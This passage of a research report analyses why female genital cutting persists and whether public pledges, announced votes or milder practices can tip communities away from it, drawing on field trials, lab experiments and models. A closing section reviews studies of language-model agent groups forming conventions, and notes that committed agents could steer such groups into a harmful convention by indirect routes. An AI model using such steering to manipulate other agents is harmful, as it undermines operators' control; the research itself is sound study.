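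In June and July 2013, nine teams of photographers and doctors visited one school in each community and photographed the feet of nearly all the new girls, about 2,300. The doctors, who were giving the children their usual medical exam, also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for cutting, and when. For girls whose henna had worn off, the researchers had only their answers to go on.

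In one community every girl had undergone cutting. In each of the other 44, some girls had been cut and others had not, and ranking the communities by their rates showed no jump between those that cut and those that did not. With about 50 girls per school, chance could move an estimate by about 14 percentage points either way, which is too little to make an all-or-nothing community look evenly split.

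The researchers also compared three statistical models of the data. In the first, all communities had the same underlying rate. In the second, which represented coordination, each community had either a fairly low rate or a fairly high one. In the third, every community had its own rate. The third fitted far better, even after a penalty for having 44 parameters when the coordination model had three. The coordination model allowed rates other than 0% and 100%, so even a loose version of the theory failed.

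A village may not match a marriage market, however. If families find spouses across several villages, those villages should all end up alike, and the test still works. But a village could contain two marriage circles, one that cuts and one that does not, and its overall rate would then lie in between even if Mackie were right about both. To address this, Efferson and colleagues asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage within the community because of the other family's practice. In every community, some said yes and others no. The researchers then extended the marriage model so that families could be strict or relaxed about this and sort themselves into separate circles. They found no stable mix of cutting and non-cutting families in this version either.

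They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, a computer task that measures how readily someone links drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. If some people lived under a cutting norm and others under a non-cutting one, the scores should have formed two separate clusters. They formed one, close to neutral. One advantage of the test is that the researchers did not need to know who marries whom. But it assumes that people come to approve of the norm they live under, while Mackie's argument is about people who keep up a custom they dislike. Two groups with different customs could therefore have similar attitudes, so the henna is stronger evidence.

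Sonja Vogt, one of the two lead authors, warned in a University of Zurich press release, *Female genital cutting is based on private values rather than social norms* (2015), that because families differ so much, a declaration may simply attract those already inclined to stop and have little effect on the rest. She inferred this from the pattern of cutting, since the study did not observe any declarations.

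### Could families still be following one another?

Efferson and colleagues rejected the simpler story in which a whole community is stuck with a custom because any family that abandoned it alone would be worse off. They did not claim that coordination is irrelevant, and some families in every community did say they would refuse a marriage over cutting. But they suggest that some families may cut because they think their religion demands it or that it makes a girl feminine, and such families would continue whatever their neighbours did.

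Congdon Fors, Isaksson and Lindskog (2021), in *Harmful Norms*, argue that a village's rate of cutting alone cannot show whether its mothers influence one another. In their model, a mother weighs her own view of cutting against the social consequences. Even when mothers influence one another, some families in a village may keep cutting while others don't, as in Novak's account of differing thresholds. A village can also reach 0% or 100% without any such influence, if its mothers all happen to agree.

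Congdon Fors and colleagues therefore looked for mothers who act against their own views, using 34 national surveys from 11 African countries between 1992 and 2018. If social pressure matters and 70% of mothers in a community favour cutting, more than 70% should have their daughters cut, because some opponents go along with the majority. Where only 30% favour it, fewer than 30% should do it. The researchers found this pattern, with behaviour more extreme than opinion, in the combined data and in most of the countries. The local rate of cutting also predicted whether a girl had been cut, even after they allowed for her mother's opinion.

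This is good evidence that families influence one another, but it does not support the all-or-nothing prediction, which community rates fitted in only a few of the countries. Over time, rates in most communities stayed close to 0% or 100% or declined steadily, and some seemed to settle in the middle. Beyond a tipping point, one would expect a collapse rather than a steady decline. The "community" in this study is a girl's ethnic group within her region, so, as with Novak's provinces, averaging could hide sudden changes in single villages.

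*Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes another study, covering 13 West African countries, that attributed 87% of the variation in the persistence of cutting to differences between individuals and households. Congdon Fors and colleagues point out that this 13-country study measured attitudes rather than behaviour. People who disagree about a custom may still all follow it, so the 87% figure is weak evidence about whether a joint pledge could work.

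It also matters whom families are trying to please. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues tested Mackie's theory in Senegal and the Gambia in 2011 and found that cutting had more to do with acceptance among other women than with marriage directly. Their results gave more support to his claim that families depend on one another's choices than to his claim about husbands. In *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020) describe the coordination theory more broadly, as the claim that cutting persists because uncut women face severe social penalties. These would include the ridicule that field researchers heard about in the Gambia.

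The evidence on marriage is mixed. Congdon Fors and colleagues cite a study of 13 African countries in which women who had undergone cutting were more likely to be married than other women of the same age, ethnic group and village. That could be because husbands prefer women who have been cut, or because families that cut are keener on early marriage. In rural Ethiopia, researchers found no significant link between cutting and the bride price, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's.

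La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a study of a radio campaign in Egypt that warned listeners between 1994 and 2003 about the damage cutting does to health. Women whose villages could receive the broadcasts when they were girls were 13% less likely to have undergone cutting, and their bride prices were 25% lower. The lower prices look like the penalty that parents fear, but the fall is too large to come only from the girls who escaped cutting. Even if their families had received nothing, the average would have dropped by about 13%. Perhaps grooms also paid less for cut brides after the campaign, or the villages differed in some other way.

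### A secret vote and a circle on the ground

Somalia is the only country where researchers have randomly assigned communities to make a public declaration about cutting and then published results. About 98% of women there have undergone some form of it. In a pilot, people strongly supported the milder form, known as Sunna, but had little enthusiasm for infibulation, so the researchers asked communities only about ending infibulation (La Ferrara, 2025, *Changing Harmful Norms*).

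The trial covered 141 communities and more than 8,000 people. Its design appears in the AEA RCT Registry's *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination* (2019), a public record where economists describe their experiments. Men and women attended separate meetings. Participants voted in secret, by card, on whether infibulation should end. Before the vote, each guessed how many of the others would support ending it, and the researchers paid those who guessed most accurately. The communities then fell into four groups:

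- In 35 communities, the control group, the meeting ended after the vote.
- In 36, a facilitator announced the result.
- In 34, the facilitator kept the result secret, drew a circle on the ground and asked everyone who wanted infibulation to end to step inside.
- In 36, the facilitator announced the result and then drew the circle.

On average, participants had overestimated their neighbours' support for infibulation, so the communities showed some pluralistic ignorance. The announcement corrected this without revealing how any individual had voted, whereas people who stepped into the circle revealed their opinion to everyone present.

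The table gives the main results for about 6,450 daughters, covering both what parents had already done and what they planned to do. For the three groups that received more than the vote, each figure is the control group's figure plus the estimated effect.

| Group | Infibulated, or due to be | Milder cut, or due to have it | Uncut, with no plans to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 5.4% | 88.8% | 3.6% |
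| Result announced | 3.6% | 87.4% | 6.8% |
| Circle | 4.7% | 89.3% | 4.3% |
| Result announced, then circle | 4.6% | 88.5% | 5.2% |

The announcement nearly doubled the share of daughters whose parents had not cut them and did not intend to, raising it by 3.2 percentage points. The increase is statistically clear, and La Ferrara reports that it came from people who had underestimated support for ending infibulation. But it is small in absolute terms, and more than nine girls in ten still faced some form of cutting. The measure also relies on parents' stated plans, which they gave after hearing at a meeting that their neighbours opposed infibulation.

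The circle alone raised the share by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The true effect might be anything from a slight decrease to an increase of more than 2.5 points, so the trial has not shown that declarations do nothing. It does show with reasonable confidence that the announcement did more than the circle. Combining the two raised the share by 1.6 points, less than the announcement alone, but that difference could also be chance.

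The effect on infibulation is less certain. *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination* (Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues) reports that the announcement reduced it by 39% over two years. A table in the paper shows a fall of a third, from 5.4% to 3.6%, which is not statistically significant. The figures probably differ because the 39% counts only girls who had already undergone infibulation, while the table also includes girls whose parents planned it. Some parents chose the milder cut instead of infibulation over those two years, but the researchers do not expect the increase in milder cuts to last, because more parents planned to leave their younger daughters uncut.

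### Why did the circle help in some places and not in others?

Gulesci and colleagues found that the circle reduced infibulation only where participants had already expected their neighbours to support ending it. La Ferrara divides the meetings at the median guess and gives the share of daughters who had undergone infibulation in each half:

| Group | Meetings that expected more support | Meetings that expected less support |
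|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 4.88% | 3.84% |
| Result announced | 2.84% | 2.27% |
| Circle | 2.11% | 5.35% |
| Result announced, then circle | 3.33% | 4.09% |

The announcement was associated with about 40% less infibulation in both the optimistic and pessimistic halves. The circle was associated with 57% less infibulation in the optimistic half but 39% more in the pessimistic half. The higher rate in the pessimistic half is a warning for anyone planning a declaration, because pessimistic communities most need help.

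However, the figures for the halves are only suggestive. If the daughters were spread evenly, each percentage rests on about 800 girls, and the difference between 5.35% and 3.84% is about a dozen girls. Girls in the same village also tend to be treated alike, so 800 girls provide less evidence than 800 independent cases would. The apparent harm could be chance. The apparent benefit among optimists is larger and less likely to be chance, but people who expect support may live in communities that differ in other ways.

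One explanation is that people decide whether to declare based on what they expect others to do. Those who expect company step into the circle, see others there, and feel safer about stopping. Those who expect to stand alone stay out, and the low turnout then confirms their fears. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe this pattern, with more people stepping in where expectations were high.

Low turnout in the circle cannot fully explain why infibulation did not fall in the pessimistic half of communities, though. In 81% of all the communities, the share of people who stepped into the circle was at least as large as the share who had voted in secret to end infibulation. Even if the other 19% were all in the pessimistic half, they would make up only about two fifths of it. So in most pessimistic communities, turnout in the circle at least matched the secret vote.

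The 81% is also surprising because, under pluralistic ignorance, one would expect fewer people to declare their opposition in public than in a secret vote. In many communities the opposite may have happened, with people claiming a view in public that they had not expressed in private. They may have followed their neighbours into the circle, or done what they thought the facilitator wanted. In *False Commitments*, the political scientist Karisa Cloward (2014) considers the same possibility for campaigns against cutting and early marriage, where people may publicly embrace an international norm because they expect money or a better reputation. If participants suspected that some people in the circle were insincere, they would have learned little from seeing it full.

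The trial's pilot was more reassuring. The numbers from the poll and the public announcements matched, according to the University of Queensland's *Subverting social norms around female genital cutting in Somalia*, which quotes David Smerdon, one of the researchers. Matching totals are what one would hope for if people declared what they believed, but the full trial shows that one cannot count on them.

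La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott add that combining the announcement with the circle worked only where the announced share was larger than the share who stepped in. Perhaps the announcement was still news in those communities because the circle understated the true support. Elsewhere, the facilitator had just told people that support was lower than the circle suggested. This explanation is a guess, and the comparison behind it is weaker than the rest of the trial. The number of people who stepped in was itself a result of the meeting, and no one stepped into a circle in the control group, so there are no matching control communities.

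A sign that someone has acted may be more convincing than a statement of opinion. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe an experiment in Sierra Leone in which children received coloured bracelets when they were vaccinated on time. Parents could use the bracelets to show their neighbours that they had had their children vaccinated, and the children were 9 percentage points more likely to complete all routine vaccinations before their first birthday. Parents who leave a daughter uncut have no such sign to show.

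The Somali circle also left out much of what campaigners elsewhere have meant by a pledge. Participants did not promise to leave their own daughters uncut or to refuse cut brides for their sons. Men and women did not see each other declare. Each community acted separately, whereas the people of Keur Simbara in Senegal first won over the villages they marry into. The circle followed a single vote rather than the months of classes that Tostan's villages had. The trial is therefore a fair test of asking people to state their opinion in public, but no one appears to have run a randomised test of the full method.

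Tostan's defenders could find some support in the results. The circle seemed to work among people who expected their neighbours to agree with them, and a village that has spent months discussing cutting should contain more such people. But if the classes create those expectations, a declaration adds less than one might infer from the number of ceremonies. A secret vote with a public result might create the same expectations more cheaply.

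### Telling people what others think

The best-known example of correcting a mistaken belief about others comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands have a large say in whether their wives work. More than 80% of the married men in the experiment agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but over 90% underestimated how many others agreed, even among their own friends and neighbours. Men who were told the true figure were much more likely to give up a little cash to sign their wives up with a job-matching service. Yanagizawa-Drott ran the experiment with two colleagues and describes it in a review he wrote with La Ferrara, who helped run the Somali trial that the review also covers.

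Signing a wife up for a service is easier to reverse than cutting a daughter, and the Saudi husbands did not have to find a daughter a husband in a village that might disapprove. Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues (2025), in *Does it matter what others think?*, tested the effect of similar information on parents in five regions of Ethiopia. In the first survey, of 3,145 parents, most overestimated how many people in their village supported cutting. Among parents who opposed it, almost half already had a cut daughter, and about a quarter of those with an uncut daughter still planned to have her cut. The more parents overestimated local support, the more likely they were to plan to have a daughter cut.

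About two and a half years later, in mid-2023, the researchers interviewed the parents again. They left out the communities and parents least favourable to cutting, whom the information might have discouraged. Using a short script, interviewers told two thirds of the remaining parents how many people out of 100 in a nearby community had disagreed that girls in their village should be cut. The figure ranged from 57 to 97, depending on the region. The other third did not hear the script.

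The script had no detectable effect on what parents thought others believed, or on their own opinion of cutting. Parents who heard it estimated local support for cutting at 0.7 percentage points lower than other parents did, against an average of about 36%, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than about 2 points. Mothers' plans did not change either. Fathers who heard the script were 8.1 points less likely to say they planned to have a daughter cut, and 4.2 points less likely to say they would have a hypothetical future daughter cut.

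The result for fathers is hard to interpret. Only 246 of them had a daughter to whom the question about plans applied, and the effect weakened when the researchers allowed for having tested four outcomes. It also fell from 8.1 points to 5.5, and was no longer statistically significant, when they left out fathers who had reported a cut daughter in the first interview and none in the second. The interviewers asked about plans minutes after reading the script, so some fathers may have given the answer they thought was expected. The effect on answers about a hypothetical daughter held up better, but those answers had no consequences for a real girl.

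The information may have been out of date, because the figures came from the first survey. The share of parents who told interviewers they agreed that girls should be cut had since fallen from 52% to about 15%, and their estimate of others' support had fallen from 61% to 36%. Gichohi and colleagues suspect that some of this change is real and some reflects a growing reluctance to admit support. Either way, a father who heard that 57 out of 100 people nearby opposed cutting may have learned nothing encouraging, though 97 should still have been news to a father who heard that figure.

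Two other differences could explain why the Somali announcement worked and the Ethiopian script did not. The Somali facilitators reported the opinions of the people in the room, while the Ethiopian interviewers described strangers in another community, whose opinions may not matter to a family's decision. The Somali announcement was also public, so everyone who heard it knew that the others had heard it too and could expect them to act on it. An Ethiopian mother who learned something in a private interview had no reason to think that her neighbours, or even her husband, knew it. Coordination theory would emphasise the second difference, but the experiments differed in too many ways to say which mattered.

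### Meetings without a declaration

Some communities have reduced cutting through discussion that did not centre on a public promise. In Sierra Leone, girls are traditionally cut when they enter a women's society called Bondo, where they also learn skills for adult life. In some communities, a local organisation led group discussions of the advantages and disadvantages of cutting. In others, it encouraged people to keep the ceremony but replace the cut with another sign of their choice. According to La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, each approach lowered a girl's chance of being cut by 7 to 8 percentage points three years later, a fall of 23%.

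These effects are larger than any the Somali circle achieved, though the comparison is loose. Cutting was far less common in these communities, since a fall of 7 to 8 percentage points is a 23% reduction only if about a third of girls in the comparison communities had been cut. Parents there would already have had uncut girls around them, and probably had less to fear from leaving a daughter uncut. The meetings also let people hear one another's opinions, so some of the effect may have come from changed expectations, even without a vote or a circle.

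Getting a community to talk does not always work. In rural Bangladesh, the Tipping Point Initiative tried to reduce child marriage by working with several groups in each community at once and promoting the rights of adolescent girls. A randomised trial in 51 communities found no statistically significant effect on behaviour.

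## How many must pledge, and who should they be?

In the Somali trial, facilitators invited everyone at a meeting to step into the circle, so the trial provides little evidence about how large a pledging group must be or whom it should include. Laboratory researchers can vary the group's size and membership, but the customs in their experiments matter far less to participants than marriage does to a family.

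### A committed quarter

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied 10 online groups of about 20 people. They paid participants for agreeing on a convention, such as a name for a pictured face, and any member of a group could meet any other. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began using a different one and never gave way. Only the share of confederates varied from group to group.

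In *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* (Atlas of Science), Damon Centola reports that groups with 17%, 19% and 21% confederates kept the old name. The new name quickly took over at 25%, and further groups at or above that share also adopted it. These percentages can't all come from groups of exactly 20, but in a group of 24, five confederates make 21% and six make 25%, so one person may have made the difference between failure and success.

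A quarter is surprisingly few, since neither name was better than the other. It can be enough because players see only their own encounters. A few will happen to meet several confederates in a row and switch, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch. If players instead matched whatever most of the group was using, the new name would need half the group.

The table shows the share of all players who end up using the new name. The figures are original calculations that assume a large population. Each ordinary player uses whichever name came up more often in their last few encounters, while the committed players never switch names.

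| Committed share | Players go by their last 5 encounters | Players go by their last 11 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 100% | 21% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |

The longer people's memories are, the less a run of chance encounters can sway them, so the committed group has to be larger. Centola likewise concludes that the tipping point depends on the social system. There is no reason to expect the 25% figure to hold for villages, where parents judge by what their neighbours have done for decades and decide only once for each daughter. Unlike pledging families, the confederates also lost nothing by holding out.

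Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence*, note that most estimates of the critical share lie between 20% and 30%. In their simulation, people copy the majority of their neighbours, and a committed minority moves around the network. Even a little movement sharply reduced the number of committed people needed, which is a reason to recruit people who travel, like the two men who walked from Keur Simbara to their relatives' villages. But the simulated people lose nothing by switching, and in most versions of the simulation the minority eventually won whatever its size.

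### When going first is expensive

*Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2017) describes an experiment in which going first carried a large penalty. Twenty people played 31 rounds. In each round they were paired at random, and each chose blue or green. A player earned 30 points for choosing their preferred colour and 20 for the other. If the two players in a pair chose differently, each lost 4 points for every person in the group who had chosen the opposite colour.

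Everyone preferred blue at first. In each later round, any player who still preferred blue had a 10% chance of changing permanently to green. The players knew this, so they could work out that a majority would probably prefer green by round 8, and about 96% by the end. Yet a player who chose green while all the others chose blue would get 30 − 76 = −46 points, compared with 20 for choosing blue.

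Groups were slow to change, and many never did. Pluralistic ignorance was not the cause, because everyone knew that nearly everyone had come to prefer green.

The researchers ran seven variations as well, with 900 participants in all and six groups for each version. Two of the variations changed the payoffs directly. From the published payoffs one can calculate how many of the other 19 players must choose green before a player who prefers green does better by choosing it:

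| Version | Others who must choose green |
|---|---|
| Standard game | 9 |
| Green worth 50 points to those who prefer it | 6 |
| Penalty of 1 point per person instead of 4 | 5 |

Andreoni and colleagues report that lower penalties, which they compare to a more tolerant society, made change more likely. An opinion poll in round 14 also made it more likely, as did promising the highest earnings to the four players who had stuck longest with the colour that eventually won. None of these worked every time. Players who disliked risk held change back, and players who enjoyed defying the majority started it.

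*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, the version published in 2021, also reports that groups allowed to set their own penalties set them too high and stayed stuck with the old colour. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon that colour.

The poll is the variation most like the Somali announcement. Players already knew roughly how many people preferred green, so the poll probably helped mainly by giving everyone a shared moment to switch and a reason to expect others to switch too. This suggests a public result can help even when people have no false belief to correct.

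Players could not make promises, but the payoffs show what a pledge would have required. If ten players who preferred green had pledged to choose it, they would have earned about 9 points each on average. Holdouts who also preferred green would have earned about −1, so they would have gained by switching. But all of them had been earning 20, and the pledgers would not have got back to 20 until 14 people had joined. This is another example of the tipping point and the self-sustaining group, here in a case where people who keep the custom lose as others leave.

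### Ten people with different thresholds

Counting pledgers is enough only if people are alike. If their thresholds differ, as in Novak's account, it also matters who pledges. Suppose the number of others who must stop before each of ten neighbours will do so is 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody will go first, so the custom persists.

A campaign that recruits the three most willing people, with thresholds of 1, 2 and 2, stalls at three because the next most willing need five people to have stopped. Two of the pledges were unnecessary, since a single pledge from one of the people with a threshold of 2 would have brought in the other two.

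If the campaign instead recruits the people with thresholds of 7, 8 and 9, the three willing people see that three neighbours have stopped, and they stop too. That makes six, which is enough for the remaining four to stop. The most resistant pledgers then no longer need their promise to keep them from resuming the custom, because everyone around them has stopped.

Resistant people, however, are harder to persuade and may be more likely to back out. The table compares three pledge groups of equal size, including a mixed one. In the last column, anyone with a threshold of 7 or more breaks the pledge before others have followed.

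| Pledgers' thresholds | Number who stop if all keep their word | Number who stop if the most resistant back out |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 10 | 0 |

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr reached a similar conclusion in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (2020), using mathematical models and simulations with female genital cutting as the main example. They found that ordinary differences between people can severely limit how far a change spreads beyond those a campaign reaches directly. They concluded that recruiting a representative sample spreads the change to others more reliably than recruiting people who already lean towards ending the custom, as campaigns often do.

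This argument comes from models, and no field experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of recruit. It still adds weight to Vogt's warning, given after the Sudan study, that declarations may mostly attract families already inclined to stop.

### When the custom marks the group

Threshold models usually assume that people care how many others have stopped but not which ones. If a custom marks membership of a group, outsiders who abandon it may have no influence, or may even make members cling to it. Suppose the ten neighbours belong to two clans, with the five lowest thresholds in one and the five highest in the other, and each person counts only those in their own clan who have stopped. The three resistant pledgers then lead nobody else to stop, because the willing people are all in the other clan.

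Ehret and colleagues tested how identity affects norm change in an experiment around the 2020 US elections, reported in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (2022). Participants earned money by coordinating their choices, and once they had established a norm, the researchers changed the incentives to favour a different one. Some groups chose between neutral labels and others between partisan political images, though the images did not affect the payoffs. The groups with neutral labels took longer to form a norm but switched quickly when the incentives changed. The groups with partisan images formed norms quickly but remained in costly disagreement after the change.

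Political identity in an American election year is an extreme case, and the experiment involved no custom that participants had grown up with. Still, the experiment shows that identity alone can stall a change that would otherwise happen quickly. In Efferson, Vogt and Fehr's models, success can likewise depend on breaking the link between the custom and the group's identity. In Appiah's account, duelling stopped being associated with gentlemen without any campaign.

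Another approach is to replace the harmful custom with a harmless one that marks the same status. The project in Sierra Leone did this when it encouraged people to replace the cut with another sign of entry into the women's society. La Ferrara recommends campaigns that preserve the cultural value of traditional norms.

### Should a pledge settle for a milder practice?

A campaign could also ask people to pledge to switch to a less harmful version of the custom. More people might agree to that, and after changing once, they might find it easier to give the custom up altogether. Or they might stop there, because a milder harm gives them less reason to go further.

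Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025), in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions*, worked out when each of these happens. Their model has a harsh practice L, a mild practice M and a harmless practice H. The intrinsic value *u* of a practice is lowest for L and highest for H. People who follow one practice put social pressure *s* on anyone who follows another, so *s*(L,H) is the pressure that followers of L put on someone who follows H. A person weighs the value of a practice against the pressure from everyone who follows a different one.

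M is a stepping stone if it draws people away from L and then loses them to H. In the version of the model where everyone is alike, this happens if and only if three conditions hold:

- *s*(L,M) ≤ *u*(M) − *u*(L), so that moving from harsh to mild is worth the disapproval.
- *s*(M,H) ≤ *u*(H) − *u*(M), so that moving from mild to harmless is worth it too.
- *s*(L,H) − *s*(L,M) > *u*(H) − *u*(M), so that someone surrounded by followers of the harsh practice does better to choose the mild one than the harmless one. If the first condition holds but this one does not, people need no stepping stone, because they can go straight to the harmless practice.

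Together, the last two conditions imply that *s*(L,H) is greater than *s*(L,M) + *s*(M,H), meaning that one big step must attract more disapproval than two small ones combined.

Take intrinsic values of 0, 3 and 5, and let the pressure be 2 from harsh on mild, 1 from mild on harmless and 6 from harsh on harmless. The first condition holds because 2 is less than 3, the second because 1 is less than 2, and the third because 6 − 2 = 4 is more than 2. One family's payoffs are as follows, assuming that any two groups put equal pressure on each other:

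| Everyone else's practice | Family follows harsh | Family follows mild | Family follows harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Mild | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| Harmless | −6 | 2 | 5 |

When everyone follows the harsh practice, a family gains by switching to the mild one but loses by giving up the custom altogether. Giving it up becomes more attractive as others switch to the mild practice. Once two thirds of families have switched, giving up the custom is the best choice for everyone, and nobody wants to go back.

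If the pressure from mild on harmless rises to 3, the second condition fails. A family surrounded by followers of the mild practice gets 3 by keeping it and only 2 by stopping, so the change ends at the mild practice.

In this second case, the mild practice can even ruin a pledge that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose that 10% of families pledge to give up the custom completely. Without the mild practice, the rest would get −0.6 by keeping the harsh one and −0.4 by stopping, so they would stop. With the mild practice available, they get 0.9 by adopting it, so they all do. The pledgers then get 2.3 if they keep their word, but would get 2.7 if they adopted the mild practice too. A pledge by one family in 12 would have been enough without the mild practice, but now at least one in six must pledge.

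Duelling in France passed through a milder form. Jindani and Young cite an estimate that more than a third of French duels in the early nineteenth century ended in a death. Duellists later returned to swords and usually stopped at first blood, and by the second half of the century only about 2% of duels were fatal. The custom lasted until around 1900, some 50 years longer than in Britain. The milder form made duels less deadly, but it may also have helped duelling survive.

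### The milder cut in Somalia

Gulesci and colleagues applied the theorem to female genital cutting in Somalia, with infibulation as L, the milder Sunna cut as M, and no cutting as H. Until the early 1990s, nearly all girls who were cut underwent infibulation. Religious leaders then began to disavow it and endorse the Sunna cut, which the great majority of girls now undergo.

The change to a milder cut has clearly reduced harm. In the survey reported in the appendix to Gulesci and colleagues, 64% of women who had undergone infibulation reported health complications, compared with 12% of those who had the milder cut. But the surveyed families who chose the milder cut did not seem much more tolerant of uncut girls. Among respondents, 69% said that parents who had infibulated their daughter would be unhappy if their son wanted to marry an uncut girl, and 53% said those parents would be unhappy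 if he wanted to marry a girl with the milder cut. And 55% thought that parents who had chosen the milder cut would be unhappy about an uncut bride.

The percentages for the two small steps add up to 108, compared with only 69 for the big step, so if they fairly measure pressure, the milder cut cannot be a stepping stone. They are a crude measure, though, because they count how many people expect unhappiness and not how strong it would be.

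The researchers' main tests used the choices families had made over about 50 years. If the milder cut were a stepping stone, parents choosing between it and no cutting should have turned towards no cutting as infibulation became rarer. Instead, they turned towards the milder cut. When the researchers estimated the model's parameters and ran it forward, the simulated population settled on the milder cut. They got the same result when they assumed that parents looked only at what others had done in the past 10 or 20 years.

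These tests rely on little variation, since almost no girls went uncut in most of those years. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect. An earlier version of the study, *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* (2021), was less definite. It found signs that the milder cut could be a stepping stone in communities where people expected less disapproval of uncut girls.

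La Ferrara also reports a simulation in which a campaign persuades 10% of the population to move from the milder cut to no cutting. The rest then follow until no cutting is the norm. In Trinity College Dublin's *Research Insights*, Selim Gulesci suggests that campaigns could keep the milder cut from becoming permanent by persuading a relatively small share of people.

The 10% figure is not precise. La Ferrara's slides report several estimates of how strongly parents respond to the number of uncut women, with very different implications. If infibulation had died out and 10% of women were uncut, the estimate from yearly data implies, by this report's own arithmetic from her figures, that about 97% of parents would leave their daughters uncut. One estimate from yearly district data implies only about 4%, so the share of uncut women would shrink again. On that estimate, a campaign would have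 to raise the share to about 14% before the rest followed.

Even 10% would be a large shift, about three times the effect of the announcement in the Somali trial. That trial also dealt only with infibulation, which most families had already given up. To move Somali families off the milder cut, a pledge would have to be a promise not to cut at all. Duarte, summarising the study for Harvard Kennedy School, suggests reducing the penalties for not cutting as one way to bring about the shift. A promise to welcome uncut brides would reduce those penalties directly, since the survey measured disapproval by asking about a son's choice of wife.

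## Can AI agents settle into a harmful convention, and who could change it?

An AI agent that does better when it does what other agents do is in a coordination game, like a family deciding whether to cut a daughter. Researchers have shown that groups of agents form conventions in simple games, and have seen agents pick up harmful habits in more realistic work. But nobody appears to have shown a group of operators (the people or firms that deploy agents and set their instructions) stuck, like the families in the marriage model, with a habit that all of them would drop if the others did.

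### Agreeing on a letter

Most of these experiments use large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 copies of the same model played a naming game like the one Centola and colleagues had used with people. At each step the researchers paired two agents at random, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions described its last five games but did not mention a wider group, so it could only try to match its current partner.

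Groups agreed on a single letter with all four models the researchers tried, which were three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With three of the four, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from 26 letters.

None of the letters was better than the others, yet some won far more often. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents that had not yet played picked each letter about half the time, but groups still tended to settle on M. The cause was how agents reacted to a mixed record. When an agent running on Llama 3.1 had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this built up over many games, so testing only an agent's first choice would have missed the bias. *Group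 size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can also strengthen or override a bias that single agents already have, depending on group size.

The researchers then took groups that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The smallest share of these committed agents that converted the whole group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 agents in a group of 24), depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

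### Negotiation or memory?

Barrie and Törnberg objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the agents might only be reproducing naming-game experiments from their training text. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model can recognise a game and still respond to what happens in it. They added that the bias differs from model to model, which is hard to explain if the models are all recalling the same published experiments.

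A later test partly supports each side. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with 12 small models and found that ten usually formed conventions. In five of those ten, agents matched from the first game, always choosing the first name in a list that everyone saw in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, these groups still agreed, but they needed 75 to 129 games instead of 50. Bin Tareaf attributes the remaining speed to a preference for certain names that all copies of a model share. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their letters, so list order cannot explain their result. A shared preference might explain part of it, though, and villagers do not start with one.

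The tipping points varied here too. Bin Tareaf estimated them for seven models, at 20% for two and 30% or 40% for the other five. In two more models, no share up to 40% overturned the convention. These results were also fragile. When Bin Tareaf laid out the agents' description as a table instead of a sentence, one model that had nearly always formed conventions formed none. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) likewise found that groups narrowed their options quickly, but only a minority of runs reached a single convention within about 200 rounds.

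### Moving back can be much harder

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured how many committed agents it takes to replace each of eight words for emotions with each of the others. The study used four small models and a mathematical description of very large groups, which was checked against simulations. With one DeepSeek model, 3% of agents being committed was enough to move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%. Another pair of words took 21% one way and 29% the other. Some changes needed no committed agents, and others were impossible with any number.

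In the marriage model, a community that has stopped cutting has no reason to start again. But if agents lean towards a harmful convention, as the DeepSeek agents leaned towards one word, operators might have to get most of the population to adopt a safer one, and a few stray agents could then undo the change. This is an extrapolation, because the words in the experiment all earned the same points. A convention that earned agents fewer points should be easier to leave.

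Committed agents sometimes did better by promoting a third word first. Fewer than 10% of these two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change did, but a few established a word that no direct push could. In one example, a group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting an intermediate word before its real target, while the direct change took 17%. If such a group waits too long to switch, everyone may settle on the intermediate word, much as Somali families settled on the milder cut. Flint and colleagues warn that ill-intentioned groups could use these routes to steer agents into a harmful convention. Defenders could also use them to lead agents out of one.

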